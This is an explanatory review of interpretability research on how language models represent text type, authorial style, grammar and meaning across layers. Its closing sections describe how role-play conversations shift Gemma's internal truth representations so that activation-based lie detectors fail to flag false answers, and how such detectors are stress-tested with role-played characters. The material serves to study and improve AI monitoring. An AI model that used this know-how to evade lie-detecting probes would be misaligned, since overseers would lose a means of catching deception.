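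Even there, whether genre or author scores higher depends on how one corrects for the number of classes. The best models were more accurate on genres, but they had only five genres to choose from, compared with 27 authors. Measured as a multiple of chance accuracy, their results were better on authors. But they closed about 38% of the gap between chance and a perfect score on genres, compared with 21% on authors.

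## How the answer changes with the layer and the way a text is summarised

The same model may appear to group the same stories by genre at one layer but not at another. In BERT, the fables separated best by text type after layer 1 and best by story after layers 4 and 5. The way a text is summarised also matters, because an average of all tokens, the last token and BERT's classification token each preserve different information about the text.

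Most of the studies so far used only one kind of pooling, so they can't show how much the choice of pooling matters. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) compared two kinds at every layer of DeepSeek-V3, a generative model with 671 billion parameters. They studied grammar and meaning in single sentences rather than text type and content in stories, but their method shows clearly how the layer and the pooling affect the answer.

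### Sentences matched in grammar or in meaning

The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write short sentences that follow fixed templates, which are sequences of word classes, and kept 2,098 sentences in 96 templates. For example, the template for "We must carefully observe the rules" is pronoun, modal verb, adverb, verb, article, plural noun. Gemini and ChatGPT then wrote a "syntax twin" for each sentence, with the same template but an unrelated meaning, such as "We can barely see the stars". ChatGPT also wrote a paraphrase with a different structure, such as "The rules must be followed with care".

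To measure similarity, the researchers tested whether the original sentences have the same neighbors as their partners. Suppose that the sentence closest to original 1 is original 7. If twin 7 is also the closest twin to twin 1, the two sets agree on this point. If twin 7 is only the 500th closest, they agree much less. The score combines these ranks in both directions:

Similarity = 1 − (1/N²) × (sum of ranks in set B of the nearest neighbors in set A + sum of ranks in set A of the nearest neighbors in set B)

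Here N is the number of pairs. The score is close to 1 if the nearest neighbors always match. It is about 0 if the two sets are unrelated, because the average rank is then about N/2. With 2,000 pairs, a score of 0.7 corresponds to an average rank of about 300, which is far better than the 1,000 or so expected by chance but well short of a perfect match. A score of 0.4 corresponds to an average rank of about 600.

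### Removing grammar or meaning

To isolate a sentence's grammar, the researchers averaged the vectors of the twins that share its template and called the result a syntactic centroid. The twins' meanings differ and should mostly cancel out, leaving the shared grammar. For the semantic centroid, they averaged the vectors of the sentence's translations into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish, which share a meaning but not words or grammar.

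They then removed the part of the sentence vector X that points in the direction of the centroid S:

X′ = X − (X · S / |S|²) S

For example, if X is (3, 4) and S is (2, 0), then X · S is 6 and |S|² is 4. The formula subtracts 1.5 times S, or (3, 0), and leaves (0, 4), which has no component along S.

Subtracting the whole centroid would be simpler but can create similarity that was not there. If neither of two sentences has a component along S, subtracting S gives both the same new component, −S. The researchers saw this when they subtracted the vectors of Spanish translations. As a control for the projection method, they also removed the centroids of randomly chosen templates or sentences.

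### Grammar at every layer, meaning in the middle

The study compared grammar using the last six tokens of each sentence and meaning using the last three. It either averaged the tokens' vectors or concatenated them (joined them end to end), which preserves their order.

With concatenated tokens, the similarity between syntax twins was above 0.7 at every layer. Averaging lowered it, but it stayed above 0.4. The similarity between paraphrases was low in the early layers, high in the middle ones, and lower again at the last layer. Averaging raised this similarity.

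Word order explains why pooling had opposite effects. Concatenation compares tokens position by position. In twins, nouns line up with nouns and verbs with verbs, but a paraphrase can put the same word in a different place. Averaging ignores position, which hides some of the grammar and makes shared meaning easier to detect. A study that only concatenated tokens would therefore make grammar look more important, relative to meaning, than a study that only averaged them.

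The low score for meaning in the early layers could partly come from using only the last three tokens. The example ends with "observe the rules" and its paraphrase with "followed with care". Both sentences contain the word "rules", but it is not among the last three words of the paraphrase. In a generative model, each layer can add information about earlier tokens to later ones, so the two endings would become more similar with depth even if the model did nothing else. However, Acevedo and colleagues got essentially the same results with six tokens on the sentences that were long enough, so the small number of tokens is probably not the main reason.

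They also calculated how much of each sentence vector's squared length lies along the two centroids. Grammar had the larger share in the early layers and meaning in the middle ones. Even in the middle layers, the two together accounted for at most about 40%, so most of the vector is something else, or is grammar and meaning that averaging does not capture.

### Can grammar and meaning be separated?

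Removing the semantic centroid hardly changed the similarity between twins, and removing a random one had about the same small effect. Removing the syntactic centroid noticeably lowered the similarity between paraphrases, especially in the middle layers, and did so more than removing a random one. The researchers conclude that grammar is fairly independent of meaning in these vectors, but that meaning depends partly on grammar. However, the two tests are not fully comparable, because the first used concatenated tokens and the second used averaged tokens.

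Their other test gave a different result. They trained a linear probe to identify a sentence's template and checked how often the correct paraphrase was among the three closest to the original sentence. The table gives the best result from any layer.

| Model | What was removed | Template identified | Paraphrase in top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Nothing | 85% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Meaning | 85% | 66% |
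| DeepSeek-V3 | Grammar | 10% | 90% |
| Qwen2-7B | Nothing | 82% | 91% |
| Qwen2-7B | Meaning | 82% | 66% |
| Qwen2-7B | Grammar | 1% | 92% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Nothing | 86% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Meaning | 86% | 42% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Grammar | 1% | 64% |

Removing grammar made the right paraphrase slightly easier to find in all three models, presumably because a sentence and its paraphrase differ in grammatical structure, which makes them harder to match.

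Another possible reason the neighbor score fell is that ChatGPT paraphrased sentences with the same template in similar ways, for instance by turning them all into the passive. The paraphrases of two sentences with the same grammar would then also share a grammar, which would raise the score for "meaning". Removing the grammar would lower that score without damaging the meaning. The claim that meaning depends on grammar therefore needs more evidence than the neighbor score.

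The sharp drop in template accuracy also doesn't prove that the grammar is gone, because the researchers trained the probe on intact sentences and tested it on altered ones. Each altered sentence has no component along the centroid of its own template, and a probe trained on altered sentences might learn to identify the template from that missing component.

### From sentences to stories

A children's story differs from a mystery in vocabulary, setting and tone as well as in sentence structure, and both can use the same sentence templates. Over a whole story, grammar helps to identify the text type mainly through how often each structure occurs. An average over hundreds of tokens could preserve those frequencies even though it loses the word order within sentences.

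The study's "meaning" might also include part of what this article calls text type. Translation usually preserves a sentence's formality and details of its setting, such as a spaceship. The semantic centroid, which is the average of six translations, would keep both, so removing it could remove formality and setting along with the events. The finding that grammar is present at every layer therefore doesn't imply that text type is too.

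The longest sentences had ten words, and the researchers say they still need to test longer ones. They suspect that grammar lies mainly in quick changes from one token to the next, and meaning in what stays constant across a sentence. If so, genre should behave more like meaning, because a story usually stays in the same genre from beginning to end.

The same method could work on the fables. For the science fiction version of the mouse fable, the text-type centroid would be the average of the science fiction versions of the other nine fables, and the story centroid would be the average of the other six versions of the mouse fable. Removing each centroid in turn and recalculating both GDVs would show whether text type and story are separable at each layer.

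### Does BERT's layer order hold in newer models?

The idea that form comes before content goes back to work on BERT. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) reported that BERT represents the steps of traditional language processing in their usual order: word classes and sentence structure, then names, then who did what to whom, and finally which expressions refer to the same thing.

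In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani examined 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1, to see whether newer models are organized like older ones. They trained probes at every layer to identify a word's dictionary form (such as "walk" for "walked") and its inflection (such as tense or number). Linear probes identified the dictionary form with an accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0 in the first layers, but accuracy fell with depth in every model, from 0.9 to 0.3 in DeBERTa-v3-large. Accuracy for inflection stayed between 0.9 and 1.0 at all layers in most of the languages tested.

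This fits the DeepSeek result, since grammatical information remained available at every layer in both studies. It also means that a study of the early layers is more likely to detect a genre's vocabulary, while tense, which helps distinguish a story from instructions, can be detected at any layer.

*Echoes of BERT*, another version of Li and Subramani's study, covers eight tasks. It reports that the order seen in BERT, with grammar in earlier layers, then meaning, then links across a text, also holds in models such as Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2. The *Model Internal Sleuthing* version covers only dictionary forms and inflection, so it supports a narrower conclusion. Li and Subramani also cite work arguing that depth alone does not explain the pattern even in BERT. None of their tasks involves genre.

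*Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) found linguistic patterns that change from layer to layer in BERT, Gemma, Qwen and Llama. When it intervened in BERT, the vectors it calls magnets affected a grammatical task more if they came from early layers, and a task about meaning more if they came from late layers. It did not test this effect in the newer models.

Information about a whole text is often easier to find in an earlier layer than in the last one. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) compared probes on the last layer with probes 60% of the way through the model. For Llama 3 8B, the earlier probes were more accurate on most of the tasks, with 67.3% versus 60.8% for sentiment in financial news and 81.2% versus 80.5% for the topic of news in Gujarati. Generative models use their last layer to choose the next word, which may be why it is less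 useful for describing the text so far.

Li and Subramani found that one or two dimensions account for nearly all the variance in the middle layers of some models, so ordinary distances between texts there would reflect little else. A study that uses raw distances could therefore find grouping by genre in earlier and later layers but not in a middle one. Acevedo and colleagues reduced this risk by capping extreme activations and scaling every vector to the same length. The GDV's scaling step also helps when the variance comes from individual dimensions.

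### Comparing the studies

The table shows which layers and pooling the main studies used. "Form" covers text type, authorial style and grammar, which are not interchangeable.

| Study | Model | Pooling | Where form shows | Where content shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krauss and colleagues | BERT base | Classification token | Text type: best at layer 1 | Story: best at layers 4 and 5 |
| Banerjee and colleagues | BERT base | Classification token | Author: no layer | Story: all layers, best in the later ones |
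| Ramezani and colleagues | BERT | Classification token | Grammatical construction: best at layers 2 to 4 | Not tested |
| Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues | Mistral-7B | Average of all tokens | Genre: improves with depth | Not tested |
| *What's in a prompt?* | Llama 3.2 1B | Last token | Author: deeper layers, mixed with content | Not tested separately |
| *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability* | GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 9B | SAE features | Not compared by layer | Topic: all four layers tested in GPT-2, only the last in Gemma |
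| Acevedo and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3 | Last 3 or 6 tokens, concatenated or averaged | Grammar: all layers | Meaning: middle layers |

In both the fables and the DeepSeek sentences, form is present from the start and content is clearest deeper in the model (at layers 4 and 5 in BERT, between a third and halfway through). This similarity is encouraging because the models and methods have little in common. The main difference is that grouping by text type weakened after BERT's first layer, while similarity in grammar stayed high throughout DeepSeek-V3. Pooling could explain some of this difference, since concatenated tokens keep the word order at every layer, whereas BERT's classification token summarises the whole text in a single vector.

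The two BERT studies disagree about which layer separates stories best. Both used the classification token and the GDV, so neither pooling nor the measure can explain the disagreement. The texts are a more likely cause, because the ten literary openings differ far more in subject than the fables do, which would give the later layers more to separate.

Genre seems to appear early in BERT and late in Mistral-7B, but these results may not conflict. The studies used different pooling methods and categories, and one measured distances while the other trained probes. A probe can improve with depth even as the distances between text types shrink, if the genre information becomes concentrated in fewer dimensions. Calculating both the GDV, which is based on distances, and a probe score at every layer of both models would show whether the models really differ.

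Authors become distinguishable only in the deeper layers of Llama 3.2 1B, probably largely because the probe uses the last token's activations. An average over all tokens includes every word from the earliest layers, so the same probe might succeed much earlier with averaged activations. "Deeper layers" in the table may therefore describe where the information reaches the last token rather than where the model first computes it.

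The late grouping by topic in Gemma 2 9B is harder to explain by pooling. Acevedo and colleagues found a similarly odd pattern in Gemma 3 12B, where similarity for meaning peaked much earlier than in DeepSeek-V3 or Qwen2-7B and then fell to its lowest point. The other two models do not show this drop. Testing Gemma 3 only at that low point would suggest that it barely represents meaning, so it is risky to compare models using results from a few selected layers.

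## Does the model use what it encodes about text type?

A probe can read text type from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use that information to predict the next word. Suppose a story contains the word "spaceship", and two sentences later the model predicts "airlock" after "The mouse opened the". A probe reads "science fiction" from the activations at that point. The prediction might depend on the direction the probe found, or only on the word "spaceship". To find out, researchers have to remove that direction from the activations and see whether "airlock" becomes less likely.

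Probes sometimes find information that has little effect on a model's behavior. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model labeled statements true or false under an instruction to deceive. They ranked the model's SAE features by how closely each matched the probe and by how strongly each affected the answer. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed up to 27% of the answers. Removing features that ranked high only for matching the probe changed about 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports a more extreme case in models that process sequences of brackets. Probes could read how deeply the brackets were nested, but removing the corresponding directions had almost no effect on the models' behavior.

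Nobody appears to have run such a test on the difference between genres such as children's stories and mysteries. The closest experiments look at the broader distinction between texts that tell a story and texts that don't.

### Measuring how story-like a text is

Liu and colleagues studied narrativity, the degree to which a text has the properties of a narrative. They scored it as the average of three ratings, each from 1 to 5:

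- Agency is high when one or two characters run through the whole passage and experience what happens.
- Event sequencing is high when the events follow one another clearly in time.
- World building is high when a reader can imagine being in the place described.

The fable of the town mouse would score high on all three, and a tax regulation would score low.

The passages came from NarraDetect, a collection of five-sentence excerpts. It covers eleven narrative genres, such as fables, memoirs and short stories, and seven non-narrative genres, such as legal texts and book reviews. People had rated 394 of the passages. Three language models rated the rest, a much larger set, and the models' ratings correlated with human ratings at about 0.88 to 0.90.

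The researchers ran the larger set through GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They recorded the activity of attention heads (which move information between tokens), neurons (the individual units inside a layer) and SAE features. They averaged each component's activity over the tokens of a passage and kept the components whose averages had a rank correlation of at least 0.5 with narrativity. In Llama, this left 28 heads, 4,157 neurons and 1,211 SAE features (about 0.1% of all its SAE features).

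### What the models lose without these components

The researchers then removed the selected components and measured prediction loss on the 394 passages that people had rated. Loss is higher when a model assigns a lower probability to the actual next token. The table shows how strongly the increase in loss correlated with narrativity.

| Removed components | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
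|---|---|---|---|
| Selected SAE features | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Same number of random SAE features | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Selected neurons | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Selected attention heads | −0.01 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

Removing the selected features hurt the model's predictions more on more story-like passages. Removing random features did not have this effect. The attention heads had little or no effect.

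The correlation of 0.84 measures how consistent this pattern is, not how large the damage was. Some of this pattern also results from how Liu and colleagues chose the features. Removing a feature means subtracting its contribution from the activations, and they chose features that are more active in stories. They therefore subtracted more from stories than from legal texts, and a larger subtraction usually does more damage, whatever the feature represents. Random features matched for the size of their contribution would have been a better comparison, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they matched theirs only in number.

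Their tests on generated text are more convincing. They gave Gemma and Llama 450 pairs of prompts that differed only in the kind of text requested, such as "Write a story about a teacher" and "Write an explanation about a teacher". Two other language models rated the results. Removing the selected features lowered narrativity by about 1.25 points in Llama and 1.5 in Gemma, averaged over the three ratings, while removing random features lowered it by 0.07 and 0.39. The gap remained when the researchers excluded prompts that had led to very short or repetitive text.

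Three of the researchers also compared 90 pairs of Llama's stories without knowing which features had been removed for each story. In 78 pairs, a majority judged the version with random features removed to be more story-like.

To see whether the three parts of narrativity could be separated, the researchers assigned each feature to the rating it tracked best and removed one group at a time. The table shows how the ratings of Llama's stories changed.

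| Removed group | Agency | Event sequencing | World building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (416 features) | −2.38 | −2.02 | −1.57 |
| Event sequencing (414 features) | −0.99 | −1.59 | −0.91 |
| World building (381 features) | −0.45 | −0.64 | −0.44 |

The feature groups are clearly not independent. Removing the agency features disrupted the sequence of events more than removing the event features did, and removing the world-building features had no specific effect on world building.

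Removing the agency features sometimes changed the type of text the model wrote. Asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, the intact Llama wrote about a cyclist who swerves to avoid a car and falls. Without the agency features, it began, "Repairing a bicycle is a task that requires patience", and then explained the steps. This is the best sign in these experiments that a model uses something like text type, because the subject stayed the same while the story became a set of instructions.

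Other outputs broke down. A story about a river turned into a string of sentences that all began "River is a place where people". The average ratings suggest that this happened more than occasionally. Llama's ordinary stories scored 4.05 for agency and its explanations scored 1.78. The altered stories scored 2.38 lower than the ordinary ones, which puts them slightly below the explanations. They also fell below the explanations on the other two ratings. If the model had only switched from telling stories to explaining, the altered stories should have scored about the same as its explanations.

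### Narrative or punctuation?

Many of the selected features seem to respond to something much simpler than narrative. Liu and colleagues looked up automatically generated descriptions of them. One Gemma feature, with a correlation of 0.86, far above the threshold, was described as "punctuation and sentence endings". Llama and GPT-2 have similar features.

The design of the dataset may explain this. Every passage has five sentences, so a passage with short sentences has more sentence endings per token. A 60-token story has one for every 12 tokens, and a 200-token legal passage has one for every 40. On average, a feature that responds only to full stops would be more than three times as active in the story as in the legal passage, and removing it would affect more than three times the share of tokens. So the feature could pass both the selection and the test on prediction loss without representing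 anything about characters or events.

Punctuation can't easily explain why a story about a bicycle turned into instructions. Other features, with descriptions such as "expressions of personal growth and emotional experiences", probably contributed more to that change, but they raise the problem of vocabulary again. A model that can no longer represent people and their feelings will write worse stories, just as one that couldn't represent spaceships would write worse science fiction, whether or not it has a separate representation of the text type.

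Results on benchmarks were mixed. In one test, the models chose the sensible ending of a four-sentence story in English. Removing the selected features lowered accuracy by 6.4 percentage points more than removing random ones in Llama, and by 9.1 points more in Gemma. Gemma also did worse in Russian, Chinese and Hindi, but Llama showed no significant extra loss in those languages. On science questions, removing the selected features had no more effect than removing random ones, which suggests the damage was not general. Tests of whether the models preferred false or unsupported statements showed no consistent effect.

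### From stories to fables

Within the fables, the activity of the selected features and neurons correlated only weakly with narrativity, at 0.10 to 0.21 depending on the model and component. This is mostly because the fables were so similar in narrativity, with an average rating of 4.54 out of 5 and a standard deviation of only 0.30. Historical texts varied much more, and the correlations there were 0.34 to 0.45.

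A more important limit for the question of genre is that narrativity doesn't separate one kind of story from another. A mouse on a space station is still a character who does things in an imaginable place, so the science fiction version of the fable should score about as high as the original, and components that track narrativity could be equally active in both. With the reservations above, the experiment shows that models use some of what distinguishes stories from other texts, but it provides no evidence about whether they use what distinguishes a fable from science fiction.

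### Interventions on an author's style

Two other studies changed activations to alter a writer's style rather than the type of text. *Atomic Literary Styling* (Enkhbayar, 2025) compared how GPT-2 Medium processes Herman Melville's story "Bartleby, the Scrivener" and GPT-4's imitations of it. Of the 32,768 neurons in layers 16 to 23, 27,122 differed significantly in activity between the two. That is more than four in five, so a significant difference is not very informative about any individual neuron.

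Enkhbayar then set some of the most discriminating neurons to zero while GPT-2 wrote new text. With 50 neurons in layer 21 set to zero, the text's score for similarity to Melville's style rose from 0.793 to 0.997. Enkhbayar concludes that neurons that respond to literary prose may interfere with writing it.

That conclusion is premature, because the results are erratic. Removing one neuron lowered the score by 13.4%, removing two made no difference, removing five lowered it by 8%, and removing ten raised it by 10.8%. Removing neurons from four layers at once lowered it by 20.7%. The score combines only the share of short words, sentence length and the number of commas, so a long, rambling sentence could score well.

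In another test, Enkhbayar amplified the neurons that preferred Melville, which also produced shorter words, longer sentences and more commas. If both removing and strengthening such neurons make a text more "literary", we probably can't infer what they do from the score. The largest effect size is also inconsistent, given as 1.4 in the paper's text and 3.12 in its tables. The paper supports little beyond the general warning that a neuron's response to a text need not match its role in writing one.

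Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, tested style more carefully, by adding something to the activations instead of removing something from them. The task was to rewrite a text in another author's style while keeping its meaning.

1. Take a sample of the target author's writing and have the model rewrite it four times with one aspect of style reversed, for example with plain language in place of figurative language.
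2. Subtract the average activations of these rewrites from those of the original sample. The difference is a vector for that aspect.
3. Repeat this for tone, perspective and structure, and merge the four vectors into one, s.
4. While the model rewrites the new text, replace its activations h with h + αs, where α sets the strength.

The researchers added the vector at layers 8 to 18 of Llama-3.2-3B and layers 11 to 31 of Qwen3-4B. On Reddit posts, Qwen's rewrites scored 0.678 out of 1 on one measure of stylistic similarity to the target author, compared with 0.533 for Yang and Carpuat's earlier prompting method. The gain was much smaller on another measure with the same scale, from 0.653 to 0.665. The rewrites also stayed slightly closer in meaning to the source. In a comparison with TinyStyler, a model trained specifically for this task, people preferred the steered text in 114 judgments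 and TinyStyler's in 71, with 25 ties.

In Llama, increasing the strength α improved the match with the target style until α reached about 0.5. Beyond that, the rewrites quickly lost the meaning of the source, so the researchers searched for a suitable strength for each text.

The researchers also checked whether the individual aspects mattered. The vectors for different aspects shared one strong common direction, so the researchers kept that direction fixed and varied only the remainder. The style score was 0.153 with the remainder reversed, 0.267 with it removed, and 0.359 with it amplified. The vector's specific content therefore affected the output, beyond any effect of simply disturbing the model.

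A vector built from an author's style can change what a model writes, even if texts hardly cluster by author. But adding the vector shows only that the model's later layers respond to it, not that the model uses the same direction without the intervention. To test that, Tran and colleagues would have to remove the direction from a model that is already imitating the author and see whether the imitation gets worse.

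The vectors also don't cleanly isolate one aspect of a text. When GPT-4.1 judged which aspect had changed most in the rewrites, it named the intended one in 93.5% of cases for tone but only 25.5% for structure. Reorganizing a text tends to change its wording and tone as well, and so would turning a fable into a news report.

A small exploratory mapping of Gemma 3 27B, built around 64 reference prompts, came closer to testing a change of text type. It blended the layer-40 activations for a request for a lighthouse story with those for "The capital of France is". The model still wrote a story, but the lighthouse keeper was named Paris. In this one example, content transferred more easily than text type, though the written request for a story was still in the prompt and may have kept the model writing one. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, so it can't show how general this is.

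### When fiction changes less than conversation

A model could also use text type to determine how it treats the claims in a text. For example, a story about people living inside the sun shouldn't change the model's answer to a question about the sun's temperature. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this from Gemma 3 27B.

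The researchers looked for a direction that separates true from false answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They included examples in which the user declared an "opposite day" and asked for wrong answers, so the direction had to track the true answer even when the user wanted the false one. They then placed various texts before new questions and checked whether true answers still fell on the "factual" side.

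Two role-played conversations changed which answers looked factual in the model's activations. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness, and in the other it explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. By the end of each, many false answers to questions on the topic looked factual and many true ones did not, while answers to general science questions stayed roughly where they were. The researchers had inserted both conversations as if the model had written them, but a conversation that it did produce had a similar effect.

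Explicit stories changed the answers much less than the conversations did. In these tests, the user asked for a science fiction story and the model's reply contained one. A story about a civilization inside the sun hardly changed the answers. A story about a language model that becomes conscious, with the same name as the tested model, changed them somewhat more.

The second story is the more useful comparison because it has the same subject as one of the conversations. But the two differ in more than text type, since the model speaks for itself over many turns in the conversation, while the story has a narrator and is a single reply. The researchers attribute the shifts to role-playing. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the "factual" side changed back and forth depending on which copy was speaking. The key difference may therefore be whether the model makes a claim in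 its own voice, and stories are a common case in which it doesn't.

The experiment also changed the input, not the model's representation of it. To show that Gemma uses a representation of "this is a story" to keep fiction apart from fact, researchers would have to remove that representation while the story is still in the context. If the answers then shifted as much as they did after the conversations, that would be strong evidence that Gemma uses it this way.

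Role-play does not always have this effect. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. With a prompt alone, the model took on the identity every time it was asked, but its internal representation of truth changed little. Even training on 300 answers in character moved its representation of the figures' false beliefs only 5% of the way from the average false statement to the average true one. The results may differ because a short character description has less influence than a long conversation in which the model has already taken a position. The studies also used different models and kinds of claim.

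### What this means for monitoring

Some researchers hope to catch a model lying by reading its activations. A probe would learn a direction for truth from ordinary questions, then flag statements that fall on the false side. The chakra conversation shows how this could fail. Gemma answered 77.8% of the chakra questions correctly without a prior conversation and none correctly after it. Its representations had also switched sides, so the probe would have classed many of the wrong answers as factual and failed to flag them.

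Attempts to control a model through its activations face the same problem. Lampinen and colleagues found that pushing Gemma's activations in one direction made it more likely to answer "yes" when there was no earlier text. The same push made it more likely to answer "no" after the chakra conversation, but "yes" after the conversation about consciousness, as intended. A push that works in one long context may therefore not work in another. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) reports that even a single harmless instruction to adopt a viewpoint can reorganize many representations at once.

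Existing lie detectors also have trouble with fictional characters. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models, half of them given in the role of someone who rejects basic facts. The roles included flat-earthers, medieval physicians, a wizard from *Harry Potter* and a Party member from *1984*. Many of the eight probes they tested failed to separate true from false answers, especially when both were given in the same role. Some probes evidently tracked whether an answer followed instructions, or how likely it was, because these usually correlate with truth in the training data. A new probe trained on data that broke some of these correlations did best overall, so better training examples can solve at least part of the problem.

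Anyone who relies on such a probe should therefore test it on the same claim as a plain answer, within an explicit story, and as a statement by a character the model is playing. A probe that works on the first two may still fail on the third.
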